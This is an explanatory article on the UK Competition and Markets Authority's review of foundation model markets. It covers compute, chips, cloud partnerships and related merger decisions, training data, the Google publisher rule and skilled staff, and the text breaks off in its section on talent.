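# The UK Competition and Markets Authority on compute, data and talent as inputs to AI foundation models

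## How the CMA asks whether an input keeps rivals out

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection authority, a government department independent of ministers. In 2023 and 2024 it reviewed the market for foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that they or their customers can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Among other things, the CMA wanted to know whether a few large technology companies could keep rivals out of this market because they control the inputs needed to build these models.

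Compute, data and expertise are the inputs that recur throughout the CMA's work. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. Most developers rent it from a cloud provider, a firm that sells computing over the internet. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Models are trained and run mainly on AI accelerator chips, which are processors designed for AI calculations. Developers use data in two stages of training: pre-training, the costly first stage on broad data, and fine-tuning, the cheaper later stage that adapts the model to a purpose. The CMA's reports use "expertise" to mean the skilled researchers and engineers whom its speeches call "talent". Any of these inputs can become a barrier to entry, a cost or obstacle that makes it hard for a new firm to enter a market and compete.

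### The review and its evidence

In March 2023 the UK government asked its regulators to consider how they could support the development of AI. The CMA opened its review on 4 May. The review's official page, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists an initial report on 18 September 2023, a short update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical update report on 16 April. The law firm Pillsbury, in *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024), wrote that the CMA also planned a further update and a paper on chips for later that year, but the timetable on the official page shows neither. The review now consists of monitoring, which the CMA uses in its other work.

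For the initial report, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), CMA staff spoke to more than 70 organisations and individuals, including model developers, businesses that use the models, consumer groups and academics. They also read public sources and recent AI research. Over the following months they met more than 30 parties for feedback, held a workshop with 45 people from civil society and universities, and went back to about 20 parties in early 2024. The CMA presents much of this testimony anonymously ("we have heard", "one stakeholder"), and it often relied on press reports for the cost of models and the terms of deals. These methods are reasonable for mapping a young market, but they don't show how common a complaint is or whether the supplier complained about had a good reason for what it did.

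A review of this kind also makes no legal finding against any firm. When the CMA opened the review, it said it would use the results to guide businesses and government and to decide whether to look further under its legal powers (LexBlog, 2023). The law firm Cooley noted in *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023) that the CMA raised no current competition concerns in its initial report.

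The CMA needs other tools to act against a firm or change a market. Merger control lets it examine a deal that gives one company control of another, or enough influence over it, and block or change the deal if it would substantially lessen competition. In a market investigation, an independent group examines in depth whether a whole market works well. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can also designate a powerful digital firm as having strategic market status (SMS) and then set rules for its conduct.

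### Ability and incentive

A firm is likely to restrict a rival's access to an input only if it has the power and a reason to do so. The last main chapter of the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) sets out how a firm might come to have both.

The CMA's argument is that some of the largest technology firms could use their control of inputs to keep rivals out. These firms are strong in compute or data and also own the products through which people reach AI, such as search engines, phones and office software. They have an incentive to restrict rivals' access to inputs because AI threatens their older products. A start-up with a capable model might power a new kind of search service, or an assistant that takes over work people now do in an office suite. A company that rents out compute and also runs a search engine therefore risks harming its search business when it helps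 such a start-up train its model. By restricting compute, data or expertise, it could protect that business and also hold back a competitor to its own or a partner's models. The CMA expected this to leave business customers and consumers with less choice, lower quality and higher prices.

The argument fits some firms better than others. In her *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* (2024), given in Washington on the day the update paper came out, CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell presented a chart of which firms are active where. It lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft under compute, and Google, Meta and Microsoft under data. Only Google and Microsoft appear under both inputs and also under search and office software. The chart was illustrative and was not meant to be complete, but it shows Amazon without a search engine or an office suite, so Amazon's reason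 to restrict a developer would have to come mainly from its own models and those of its partners.

The CMA left two further conditions largely unexamined at this stage. First, a refusal excludes a developer only if the developer cannot buy the same thing elsewhere, so the continuing chip shortage that the CMA pointed to matters. Second, a cloud provider that turns a customer away loses rental income, so the refusal is profitable only if the business it protects is worth more. The April 2024 discussion of this risk contains no estimate of either amount. In the initial report, the CMA had left open whether firms active at several levels of the industry would have an incentive to shut out competitors. Seven months later it suspected this more strongly, writing that they "could" have both the ability and the incentive.

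### Expensive inputs and withheld ones

An input can keep a newcomer out simply because it costs too much. When chips are scarce, their price rises for everybody, and a developer with little money drops out even though nobody has treated it unfairly. An input can also keep a newcomer out because its holder withholds it, which means the holder refuses to sell to a competitor, supplies it last, or charges it more than a customer who poses no threat. A competition authority can act against withholding but can do very little about scarcity itself.

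The CMA's wording allows for a difference between an input that is expensive and one that is withheld. In its initial report, it asked that developers should get inputs "on fair commercial terms without undue restrictions", which a high price need not violate. But the April 2024 reports do not keep the two separate. One paragraph covers the shortage of chips, the worry that incumbents could use control over compute in their own interests, and a contest for staff that the richest firms may win. A firm that outbids a start-up for an engineer makes the engineer more expensive but does not withhold anything the start-up had a claim to. Cardell acknowledged in her speech that businesses are free to hire in a competitive market, and that some of the concentration of control over inputs was possibly inevitable. She worried that challengers might find it impossible, in practice, to hire or keep any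 of the few people who can build these models.

To establish that a supplier is withholding an input, an investigator would want evidence that the supplier had spare capacity and a customer willing to pay, but refused to sell or offered terms that neither cost nor risk explains. Interviews can suggest where to look for such a case, but they seldom settle whether withholding occurred.

The CMA counted capital as a fourth input. The short version of its initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), explained that capital pays for cloud services or supercomputers, a skilled workforce and possibly high-quality data. In 2023 smaller developers were finding investors. Mistral AI, a French start-up, raised $113 million four weeks after it was founded, and Adept, Cohere and Stability AI had also raised money to build and release models. The CMA was uncertain how this funding would affect smaller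 firms in the long term. It also noted that some of the largest investments came from companies that supply compute, including $13 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI over three rounds. Funding helps a developer pay high prices, but it doesn't help if a supplier refuses to sell, and where the investor is also the supplier, raising money may deepen the developer's dependence.

### What the answer depends on

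The initial report sketched a good outcome and a bad one. In the good one, several independent developers compete to produce the leading models, and innovative newcomers can get the inputs they need. In the bad one, restricted access leaves a handful of firms able to keep their models closed and impose unfair prices and terms. Which way the market goes would depend, the CMA thought, on six uncertainties:

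- whether developers will need proprietary data, meaning data that a firm owns or licenses and that others cannot freely use;
- whether models will go on getting larger;
- whether models will become so general that a few of them can serve most users;
- whether a developer needs cutting-edge performance in order to compete;
- whether large technology companies and early movers will have a lasting advantage, for instance from economies of scale or from the feedback of their users;
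- whether open-source models, which others can take and build on, will remain a key part of the market.

Some summaries count five, because they leave out the question about general models, and the CMA's short version condenses the list to four.

The answers to these questions interact. If performance keeps rising with size and customers will accept only the best model, compute and data become a high barrier, and whoever controls them can decide who competes. If a small model is good enough to sort customer reviews or write product descriptions, two of the CMA's examples, a newcomer can do without most of that compute. How far an input can keep rivals out therefore depends on the technology and on what customers want, and both were changing quickly while the CMA was writing.

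### The harder line of 2024

In September 2023 the CMA's tone was mild. Its press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* (2023), quoted Cardell on the hope that a collaborative approach would bring out the best in the technology, with a reminder that the CMA was "ready to intervene where necessary". By the following April the authority was concerned that the sector was developing "in ways that risk negative market outcomes". In the update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it named three risks:

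1. A firm that controls a critical input may hold it back from others in order to protect itself from rivals.
2. Companies that are already strong in consumer or business markets could use that strength to steer customers' choice of AI services and hamper competitors in deploying models.
3. Partnerships between key players could reinforce or extend the market power that those players already have.

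The risks are connected, because a partnership may give a cloud provider a stake in one developer and so a reason to be less helpful to the others. The CMA added that the market could tip towards one or a few providers if, for example, there were strong network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Its evidence for this was thin, since in September it had written that it was unclear whether the models then in use benefited from network effects.

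In her Washington speech, Cardell said that when the CMA's work began "we were curious", but now "we have real concerns". Her reasons were the growing presence of a few established firms at every level of the industry and the experience of earlier digital markets. She asked whether competition authorities could have responded faster to the rise of the large platforms, and answered that they almost certainly could. She did not accuse any firm of refusing to supply an input to a model developer.

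The CMA's interim remedy was a set of principles, seven in the proposal and six in the final version because, as Pillsbury noted, the CMA merged "flexibility" into "choice". The principle that concerns inputs is "access", which in the September wording was "ongoing ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions". In the technical update report, the CMA explained the reasoning behind the final principle, which is that a market works better when developers can readily get compute, data and skilled staff without undue restrictions, and when neither strong partnerships nor firms active at several levels of the industry make it harder for others to compete. The addition about partnerships extends the principle from the supply of an input to the ties between supplier and customer. The principles are not binding, but the CMA "urged" firms to comply and said that it would step up its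 use of merger control, assess the effect of foundation models in its cloud market investigation, and consider compute as a possible subject for its new digital powers.

Other authorities shared the concern. On 23 July 2024 the heads of the CMA, the US Federal Trade Commission and the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, together with the European Union's competition commissioner, published the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They named specialised chips, substantial compute, data at scale and specialist expertise as critical ingredients, and warned that a small number of companies could exploit bottlenecks in them. The three risks they identified closely follow the CMA's. Their three principles are fair dealing, interoperability (the ability of different products to work together)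 and choice; they do not include access. The four authorities took on no joint powers, and each continued to make its own decisions.

### Objections to the reasoning

Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm that advises companies on competition law, objected in *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report* (2023) that the CMA had given no evidence that any of its uncertainties was likely to materialise. On compute, the firm noted that the CMA had heard that developers with existing ties to a cloud provider were more likely to get the capacity they needed, but the CMA had not suggested that any provider had refused to supply developers or was likely to. After the CMA's April 2024 reports, the firm repeated its objection and added that new chips were coming to market, which would make it easier for developers to run their own compute.

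The CMA had already answered the general charge in a footnote to its initial report, where it called its outcomes "necessarily stylised" and did not claim that any of them would come about. It conceded that it lacked evidence for them but denied that the exercise needed any. That is a reasonable defence of a list of open questions, but a weaker one of the April reports, which presented those questions as risks. For those reports, the CMA relied on Cardell's argument from history that if an authority waits for proof of harm in a digital market, the market may already have tipped. This is a good reason to watch closely and open investigations, but it would not justify imposing a remedy on a particular firm, and the CMA did not say that it would.

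The other main objection is based on the number of new models. The CMA cited a count by the Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, which found more than 120 releases between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the worldwide total to over 330. The law firm Linklaters wrote in *Oops AI did it again* (2024) that so much entry by such a variety of firms looked on its face like competition working very well, and found it odd that the CMA's tone hardened at the same time. The CMA wrote that several players were pushing the frontier and competing intensely for investment and talent, but that it was concerned about whether this could last. The count of models is also a poor measure of independence. One company can release many models, some models soon become obsolete, and a new developer that rents compute from an established competitor adds to the total while remaining exposed to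 the risk the CMA described. Deciding between the two readings would require evidence on the terms such developers get and whether they could use other suppliers.

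## Compute, chips and partnerships with cloud providers

Training a foundation model takes a vast number of calculations, many of which can run at the same time. Conventional processors are too slow for this, so developers connect hundreds or thousands of AI accelerator chips and run them for days or weeks. When the CMA published its initial report in September 2023, the American company Nvidia was the main supplier of these chips, with its graphics processing units (GPUs).

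The CMA attributed Nvidia's lead partly to software. Nvidia had long ensured that the standard tools for building neural networks ran well on its chips, so a rival with equally fast hardware still had to give programmers a reason to switch. High fixed costs in chip manufacturing also favour the largest sellers, and according to press reports other chipmakers were struggling to compete. Google had designed its own accelerator, the TPU, and rated the fourth version about level with Nvidia's previous-generation flagship, the A100, but developers could rent TPUs only from Google.

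GPUs for AI servers were in short supply, and access was worse in the UK than in other regions. None of the three largest cloud providers offered A100s at their UK sites, and Google offered its fourth-generation TPUs only in the United States. British developers could still rent chips abroad, which would be enough for most purposes but not for training on personal data, such as medical records, that they might not be allowed to store in another country.

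### What a training run cost

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models cost more to train because they take more calculations and learn best from more data. The CMA cited estimated compute costs of about $4 million for LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, and $100 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia built with 530 billion parameters. OpenAI had reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4, though that figure may cover more than compute.

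These numbers are rough. Developers seldom publish what they pay, and customers that commit to large volumes can usually negotiate a price below the advertised one. The CMA's data on the training runs illustrate the uncertainty. LLaMA ran on 2,048 A100s for 21 days, or about one million chip-hours, so $4 million implies a price of about $4 per chip-hour. Megatron-Turing ran on 4,480 A100s for 90 days, or nearly ten million chip-hours, at an implied price of about $10 per chip-hour. The two estimates probably don't include the same costs. Still, they show that compute alone cost millions of dollars for a large pre-trained model, and tens of millions or more for the very largest.

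### A start-up looks for chips

In 2023, a start-up that wanted to train a model on the scale of LLaMA and had no data centre would go to a cloud provider. The CMA heard that most developers would not build their own data centre because of the upfront cost. Public supercomputers can be an option for research. Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, developed its model BLOOM on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer, but each project there needs a research grant, which makes it impractical as a basis for a business. The CMA described three ways of buying compute from cloud providers.

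The start-up can rent chips from a cloud provider on demand, at the advertised price and without any commitment. This suits small jobs, but the start-up needs about 2,000 chips at once for three weeks to train its model. The provider doesn't guarantee that enough chips will be free for training, or later when customers start using the model.

A start-up can reserve capacity, typically for one or three years, at a lower rate. The provider then guarantees the chips, but the start-up may wait six to nine months for them. It may also have to pay for more computing time than it needs. If it reserves 2,048 chips for a year, it pays for about 17 times as many chip-hours as its training run needs. About 120 chips would supply the right number of chip-hours, but training would then take the whole year. A company with other work for the chips, such as further experiments or a product with many users,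 can fill the spare time, but a start-up with one model to train will find that hard.

A start-up can also form a partnership with a cloud provider. The provider might use the start-up's model in its own services, as Microsoft used GPT-4 in its search engine Bing, or offer it to cloud customers, as AWS did with an image generator from Stability AI. In return, the start-up gets cheaper compute, a higher place in the queue, and perhaps early access to new chips. Some people the CMA spoke to called such a partnership necessary or "critically important" for developing foundation models. Without one, a start-up that rents on demand may not get chips at all, and one that reserves them has to wait months and make a large commitment before it has anything to sell.

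Only a few developers had secured a partnership. The CMA thought that providers might prioritise established partners, or those whose work fitted the provider's strategy, and it heard a concern that larger companies were "first in line" for big clusters of chips. Providers did give some start-ups cloud credits. But in a shortage a provider has to choose among its customers, and preferring the one that will spend more for longer is ordinary commercial behaviour. The CMA also drew on a cloud market study by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, but Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out that the study covered how easily customers could switch provider or use several, and did not consider refusals to supply.

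### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A developer that starts from an existing model avoids most of this expense. Fine-tuning can run on a single GPU or even an ordinary processor, and the CMA heard no complaints about access to compute for it. Fine-tuning cost about $100 for the chatbot Koala, $300 for Vicuna-13B and $600 for Alpaca. Techniques such as low-rank adaptation help keep the cost down. Microsoft developed this method, which trains a small number of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

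All three chatbots are adaptations of LLaMA, so Meta had already paid for the pre-training, which is the expensive part. As the CMA recognised, others can keep up this cheaply only while some developer with millions to spend continues to release good pre-trained models. If the releases stopped, people could still adapt the old models, but these would fall further behind.

By April 2024 there was little sign that developers had stopped releasing open models. Among the models that the Stanford centre had recorded since September 2023, the CMA counted 52 open-source models and 21 closed or limited ones, and Meta had confirmed that it was training Llama 3. But a model's owner can decide not to release the next version. A business that relies on fine-tuning therefore depends less on cloud providers and more on the developers that release models.

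A developer that fine-tunes a model also has to pay for inference, the computing done every time somebody uses the model. A single answer costs very little, but the total cost grows with the number of users and the size of the model. In 2023 the CMA had heard no specific concerns about access to compute for inference, but it thought that companies with their own data centres, or close ties to a company that has them, probably paid less for it.

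### The update of April 2024

Seven months after the initial report, developers were still having trouble getting the newest chips. The CMA cited press reports of waits of up to 52 weeks for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, and some of the people it spoke to blamed limited manufacturing capacity. Meanwhile, Meta was aiming to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

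Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all released or announced rivals to Nvidia's chips, and some in the industry expected more competition as a result. AMD and Intel can sell theirs to any cloud provider or data centre. Chips from Microsoft, Google and Amazon make those companies less dependent on Nvidia, but a start-up that adapts its software to one of these chips may find it harder to leave the maker's cloud.

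Developers were also trying to get more out of small models, partly because compute was so expensive. Microsoft reported that its 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on some tests of coding and common-sense reasoning. Other developers used designs that activate only part of a large model for any one task. A company's results on selected tests are weak evidence that its small model can generally replace a large one. Demand for compute also kept rising at the frontier, where Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model at the time, with far more compute than earlier models.

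The CMA had also begun to map partnerships. It found more than 90 since 2019 that involved Nvidia or one of five large technology companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In a press release, the CMA called this an "interconnected web". The count is broad because the CMA included relationships that either company publicly described as a partnership or collaboration, and the partners include businesses that deploy models, provide data or make tools for developers. A deal for Shutterstock's images counts the same as Microsoft's supply of supercomputers to OpenAI. Most of the partnerships did not seem to involve a stake of 50% or more. The number is good evidence that the same few companies are involved across the industry, but it doesn't show how many developers depend on a partner for compute.

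Linklaters took Nvidia's addition to the group as a sign that the CMA would scrutinise the company much more. But the CMA appears never to have published its planned paper on chips. In late 2025, the technical update report was still the latest item on the review's official page.

### Three partnerships under merger law

The CMA could use merger control to test its concern about partnerships on real contracts. It reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google parent Alphabet's separate partnerships with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It concluded that it had no jurisdiction over any of them, though for different reasons.

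Under UK law, the CMA must establish that there is a "relevant merger situation" before it can act against a deal. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control, and the deal must have a sufficient connection with the UK. In 2024 this meant that the target had a UK turnover of more than £70 million, or that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of a product or service in the country. Completed deals are also subject to a time limit of four months from the deal or from the material facts becoming public, whichever is later.

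Control has three levels. With material influence, the lowest level, the acquirer can affect the target's commercial policy. With de facto control it can determine that policy, and with a controlling interest it has full legal control. Moving up a level can count as a new merger. The CMA has to decide whether the deal substantially lessens competition only when all these conditions hold.

In its May 2024 decision *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI*, the CMA accepted that a contract to supply compute can give a cloud provider material influence over an AI developer if it makes the developer dependent on that provider. Mistral was not dependent in this way. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* that the contract had no exclusivity or lock-in, and that Microsoft stood to hold less than 1% of Mistral.

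Amazon's ties to Anthropic were much closer. Amazon had invested $4 billion and become Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic was to train and run future models on Amazon's own chips. Amazon also had a right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. In its September 2024 decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover was too low to qualify the deal for merger review, and it could find no product or service of which the two companies together supplied a quarter. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It noted that the compute agreement was not exclusive, but did not assess how much influence the agreement gave Amazon. The outcome depended on Anthropic's UK sales, which are a poor guide to how much a young developer matters to competition.

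Two months later, the CMA did decide the question of influence in Google's case, concluding that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic, its right to be consulted, its funding, its distribution of Claude and its supply of compute. The CMA also reviewed a large number of internal documents. The law firm Weil observed that the CMA relied in particular on the non-exclusive terms for compute and distribution. The partnership again did not meet the turnover test, and the CMA left the share-of-supply test undecided.

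The Microsoft case contains the most direct evidence on compute. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had for years been its exclusive supplier. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019, but the CMA was too late to review how it had acquired that influence. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It began to suspect this after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days agreed to his return, which Microsoft actively supported. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it invited comments that December but formally opened the inquiry only on 4 March 2025, the day before it announced its decision.

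OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it. In September 2024 it changed its account and gave examples of pressure Microsoft could apply. The two companies were reworking their contract around that time, so OpenAI had an interest in the matter, but the CMA also had internal documents from both companies. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that control over compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". An action by Microsoft had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The published text omits what the action was, for commercial confidentiality.

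In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft got a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI could buy any capacity Microsoft did not supply from other providers. OpenAI could also have others build capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. The CMA gave particular weight to the new terms when it concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA did not say what it would have concluded under the old contract.

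The CMA reached no conclusion on harm in any of the three cases. In the Microsoft decision, it wrote that a lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) and TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* present these outcomes as clearances, which wrongly suggests that the CMA had looked for harm and found none.

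The CMA's main concern about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from competing cloud providers and software companies. Had the CMA gone on to a full review, it would have spent much of its effort on this. In April 2024 it had also feared that a firm with control over compute might withhold it from rival developers. The three decisions contain no finding on whether that happened, but they show that an exclusive contract can make even a leading developer vulnerable to its supplier.

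### Buying from several clouds

By early 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had more than one source of compute. Anthropic bought from Amazon and Google, and a Google spokesperson told TechRepublic that Anthropic was free to use several cloud providers. OpenAI's new terms with Microsoft allowed it to pursue the Stargate Project, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. According to the CMA, the venture planned to invest an initial $100 billion in American infrastructure for OpenAI. That is about a thousand times the reported cost of GPT-4, but the comparison is loose because the money would pay for data centres that can train and run many models over several years.

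Each supplier has less power over a developer that has several, so these arrangements weaken the concern about lock-in for the companies that have them. But OpenAI and Anthropic had bargaining power because they had billions of dollars from investors and any cloud provider would want them as customers. The start-ups whose complaints the CMA reported in 2023 lacked that power, and the leaders' contracts do not show that anyone else's wait for chips became shorter. Anthropic's two suppliers, Amazon and Google, had also invested in it and developed competing foundation models.

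## Data and expert talent

Besides chips, a developer needs training data and people who know how to run the training. The argument that a rival could be shut out is weaker for data and staff than for compute, because much of the data is free and skilled staff can change employers.

Pre-training uses most of the data. The CMA heard that volume matters a great deal at this stage, and cited an experiment in which a model with 70 billion parameters outperformed one with 280 billion because its developers had used more data. Quality matters too, because a model gains more from each word of good text. Fine-tuning takes far less data, but that data has to reflect the specialist knowledge the model needs.

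### The public web and search indexes

Most pre-training data comes from the public web. Any developer can collect it with a crawler, a program that visits and copies pages, or download a free collection that someone else has crawled. Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI used only freely available sources to pre-train LLaMA, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

A company with a search engine may get better web data than other developers. Website owners often block or slow down crawlers, but they usually admit a search engine's crawler because they want to appear in its results. A search engine also has a web index, an organised copy of what it has crawled, which helps its owner tell useful pages from junk. One organisation told the CMA that cleaning ordinary crawled data to a comparable standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. Others thought that free collections such as C4 were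 about as useful for pre-training, and many strong models came from developers without an index.

The estimate of tens of millions comes from one organisation. If it is right, this would far exceed the cost of compute for a model like LLaMA, but a developer that could afford to build a model like GPT-4 could afford this too.

The CMA also cited press reports from early 2023 that Microsoft had raised the price of data from its Bing index and told the operators of rival AI chatbots to stop using it. This is the closest the CMA's evidence on data comes to showing a company withholding an input from competitors. The CMA mentioned the reports in one sentence and did not examine Microsoft's reasons.

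Copyright law could make the web less useful to newcomers. If courts or lawmakers restrict training on crawled pages, companies that own data or can afford to license it will benefit, and so may early developers that have already trained on the pages. In 2023 the CMA said that a lawsuit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI might settle the matter. The case left it unsettled because Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of Getty's remaining claims.

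### Data that developers buy or already own

Website owners have increasingly asked to be paid for their data. Reddit, Twitter and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow moved to charge more for it in 2023. By April 2024 OpenAI had agreements with the Associated Press, the image library Shutterstock and the publisher Axel Springer, and Google had agreements with Reddit and Stack Overflow. Apple was reportedly discussing deals worth at least $50 million with news publishers.

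In its initial report, the CMA was unsure whether any company would have an advantage in buying data, given how much money some start-ups had raised. Seven months later, it reported a concern that large technology firms would use their bargaining power, or exclusive contracts, to get data that smaller firms could not. It did not say that any of the deals it listed were exclusive. Some of the sellers in those deals have since supplied more than one developer. Reddit made an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, three months after its deal with Google, and the Associated Press agreed to supply Google in January 2025. But Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had taken Reddit's data without permission. Even when an owner sells to everybody, access depends on money, which favours the largest firms.

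Technology companies gather data from their own services that rivals may be unable to buy. The CMA heard that photos, videos, books and users' interactions could all be useful for pre-training. It mentioned speculation that YouTube could be especially valuable to Google because it combines conversational video with subtitles. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the images and videos people share publicly on Meta's services outnumber those in Common Crawl, a very large free collection of web pages. But he was promoting Meta's prospects, and the number of images is a poor guide to how much a model would gain from them. Privacy and intellectual property law may also limit how a company uses its users' material. Those the CMA consulted had mixed views, and one thought such data was less important for tasks like summarising and analysis.

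Specialised data is more widely held. Many businesses own records that could help adapt a model to their field, and Bloomberg built a 50-billion-parameter model using financial data. The CMA thought the risk of a barrier would vary by sector, depending on who already held the data.

Developers also need alignment data, the example answers and ratings they use to make a model behave as people expect. They can have their own staff produce it or buy it from specialists such as Scale AI and Surge AI. The CMA heard estimates that this too costs tens of millions of dollars. Some organisations considered it costly and difficult to obtain, especially for subjects like medicine that need qualified annotators, while others thought start-ups with venture capital could afford it.

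### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate synthetic data, often with an existing model. In 2023 the CMA was cautious about this because two studies had found a risk of "model collapse", in which errors in generated data build up as developers train new models on it, until the models lose what they learned from the original data. By April 2024 Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had used some synthetic data to train Phi-2, Claude 3 and Gemma, and the CMA thought it increasingly viable for certain purposes, though one organisation had still not found a workable source at scale.

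In principle, anyone with a capable model and enough compute can produce synthetic data. But in 2023 OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, Google had a similar restriction, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 limited the use of its output to improve other language models. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and the CMA noted that such terms might rule out this method in the long run. Companies are therefore restricting an input that their competitors want. The terms affect newcomers most, because a developer with a strong model of its own can produce synthetic data without another company's permission.

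### Feedback from users

The developer of a popular chatbot has data that no newcomer has. When people rate the chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down, the developer can use the ratings to train the next version. If that version is better, it attracts more users, who leave more ratings. In other digital markets, this kind of feedback loop has helped the leader stay ahead.

The CMA found that the feedback loop was limited in practice because developers had to review feedback by hand for quality and safety before using it to improve a model. They therefore updated their models only from time to time, and manual review might cap how much feedback they could use. However, one company with many users had not yet seen the value of additional feedback decline.

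In 2024 one organisation asked the CMA whether models might come to learn from users as recommendation systems do, using one person's feedback to shape answers for others with similar tastes. Another replied it could not currently retrain its models on feedback and that doing so would be very expensive. The CMA concluded that feedback loops could become a significant barrier to entry, but it had no measurements of how much a model improves with, say, ten times as many ratings. Without them, it is hard to know whether a newcomer would need millions of users or could buy enough ratings from a specialist.

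### The forecast that text would run out

In April 2024 the CMA understood that no single source of data was a "must-have". It warned that this could change, most likely because of a shortage of good free text. Its initial report had cited a 2022 forecast that developers might use up the stock of high-quality text by about 2026. Some of the organisations it consulted described diminishing returns, because the public data they were now adding was repetitive or of lower quality, but they did not expect a hard limit.

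Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI revised their forecast in 2024. They now expected developers to use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They changed their estimate because carefully filtered web pages worked better than they had assumed, and because developers could train on the same text several times.

The original deadline has arrived, and developers are still releasing better models. They have learned to get more out of the text they have, they use more synthetic data, and they train models on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Their progress therefore does not show that good text is plentiful. The CMA allowed for such improvements in 2023, when it wrote that large volumes of data might give less of an advantage if developers found more efficient methods and these spread to competitors.

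Human writing has still kept its value. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to license articles from the New York Times, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. The settlement covers past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for the future, but few start-ups could afford to pay that much. The evidence so far is that good data has become more expensive, with little sign that its owners are refusing to sell.

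### The CMA's rule on Google and publishers

Publishers have to allow Google's crawler if they want to appear in Google's search results, but they can block or charge the crawlers of developers that have no search engine. Google could therefore obtain content for its AI on terms unavailable to its competitors, and the CMA acted on this in 2026.

The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025. On 3 June 2026 it imposed its first conduct requirement under the new law, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold the content they provide for search from its generative AI, both in AI features within search and in separate products such as the Gemini assistant. Publishers can withhold it from training, including fine-tuning, and from grounding,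 in which a model draws on web pages while it answers a question. Google may not demote publishers in ordinary search results for using these controls. According to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also explain how it uses their content, give them figures on how users engage with it, and take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately.

The rule does not require Google to remove content that it has already used to train a model, and it allows Google to use open-source datasets even if they contain pages that a publisher has withheld. Many publishers objected to the exception for open-source datasets, but the CMA considered it acceptable because anyone can use them. Publishers had also asked for separate controls over training and grounding, which the CMA did not require. Google feared that publishers would use separate controls to allow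 grounding, which may bring them visitors, while refusing the training that makes Google's AI products possible.

Some respondents doubted that publishers could realistically use the controls, because Google shows its AI Overviews so prominently in search results. They wanted the CMA to set terms for payment. The CMA expects the rule to strengthen publishers' bargaining position. When it announced the rule, it said it might take further action.

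Most of the rule was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search. Google will offer the controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

Rival developers benefit indirectly. Google loses some of its privileged access to publishers' content, but its competitors gain no access to Google's index. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, had argued in March 2026 that the CMA's proposed rules for search would do little to make critical data available to competing search services.

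### Skilled staff

Pre-training, or training a large model from scratch, takes up-to-date knowledge of machine learning and practical experience of handling huge datasets and running thousands of chips at once. The CMA found that pre-training skills were especially scarce because only engineers with access to the necessary infrastructure, which was in industry, had been able to acquire them.

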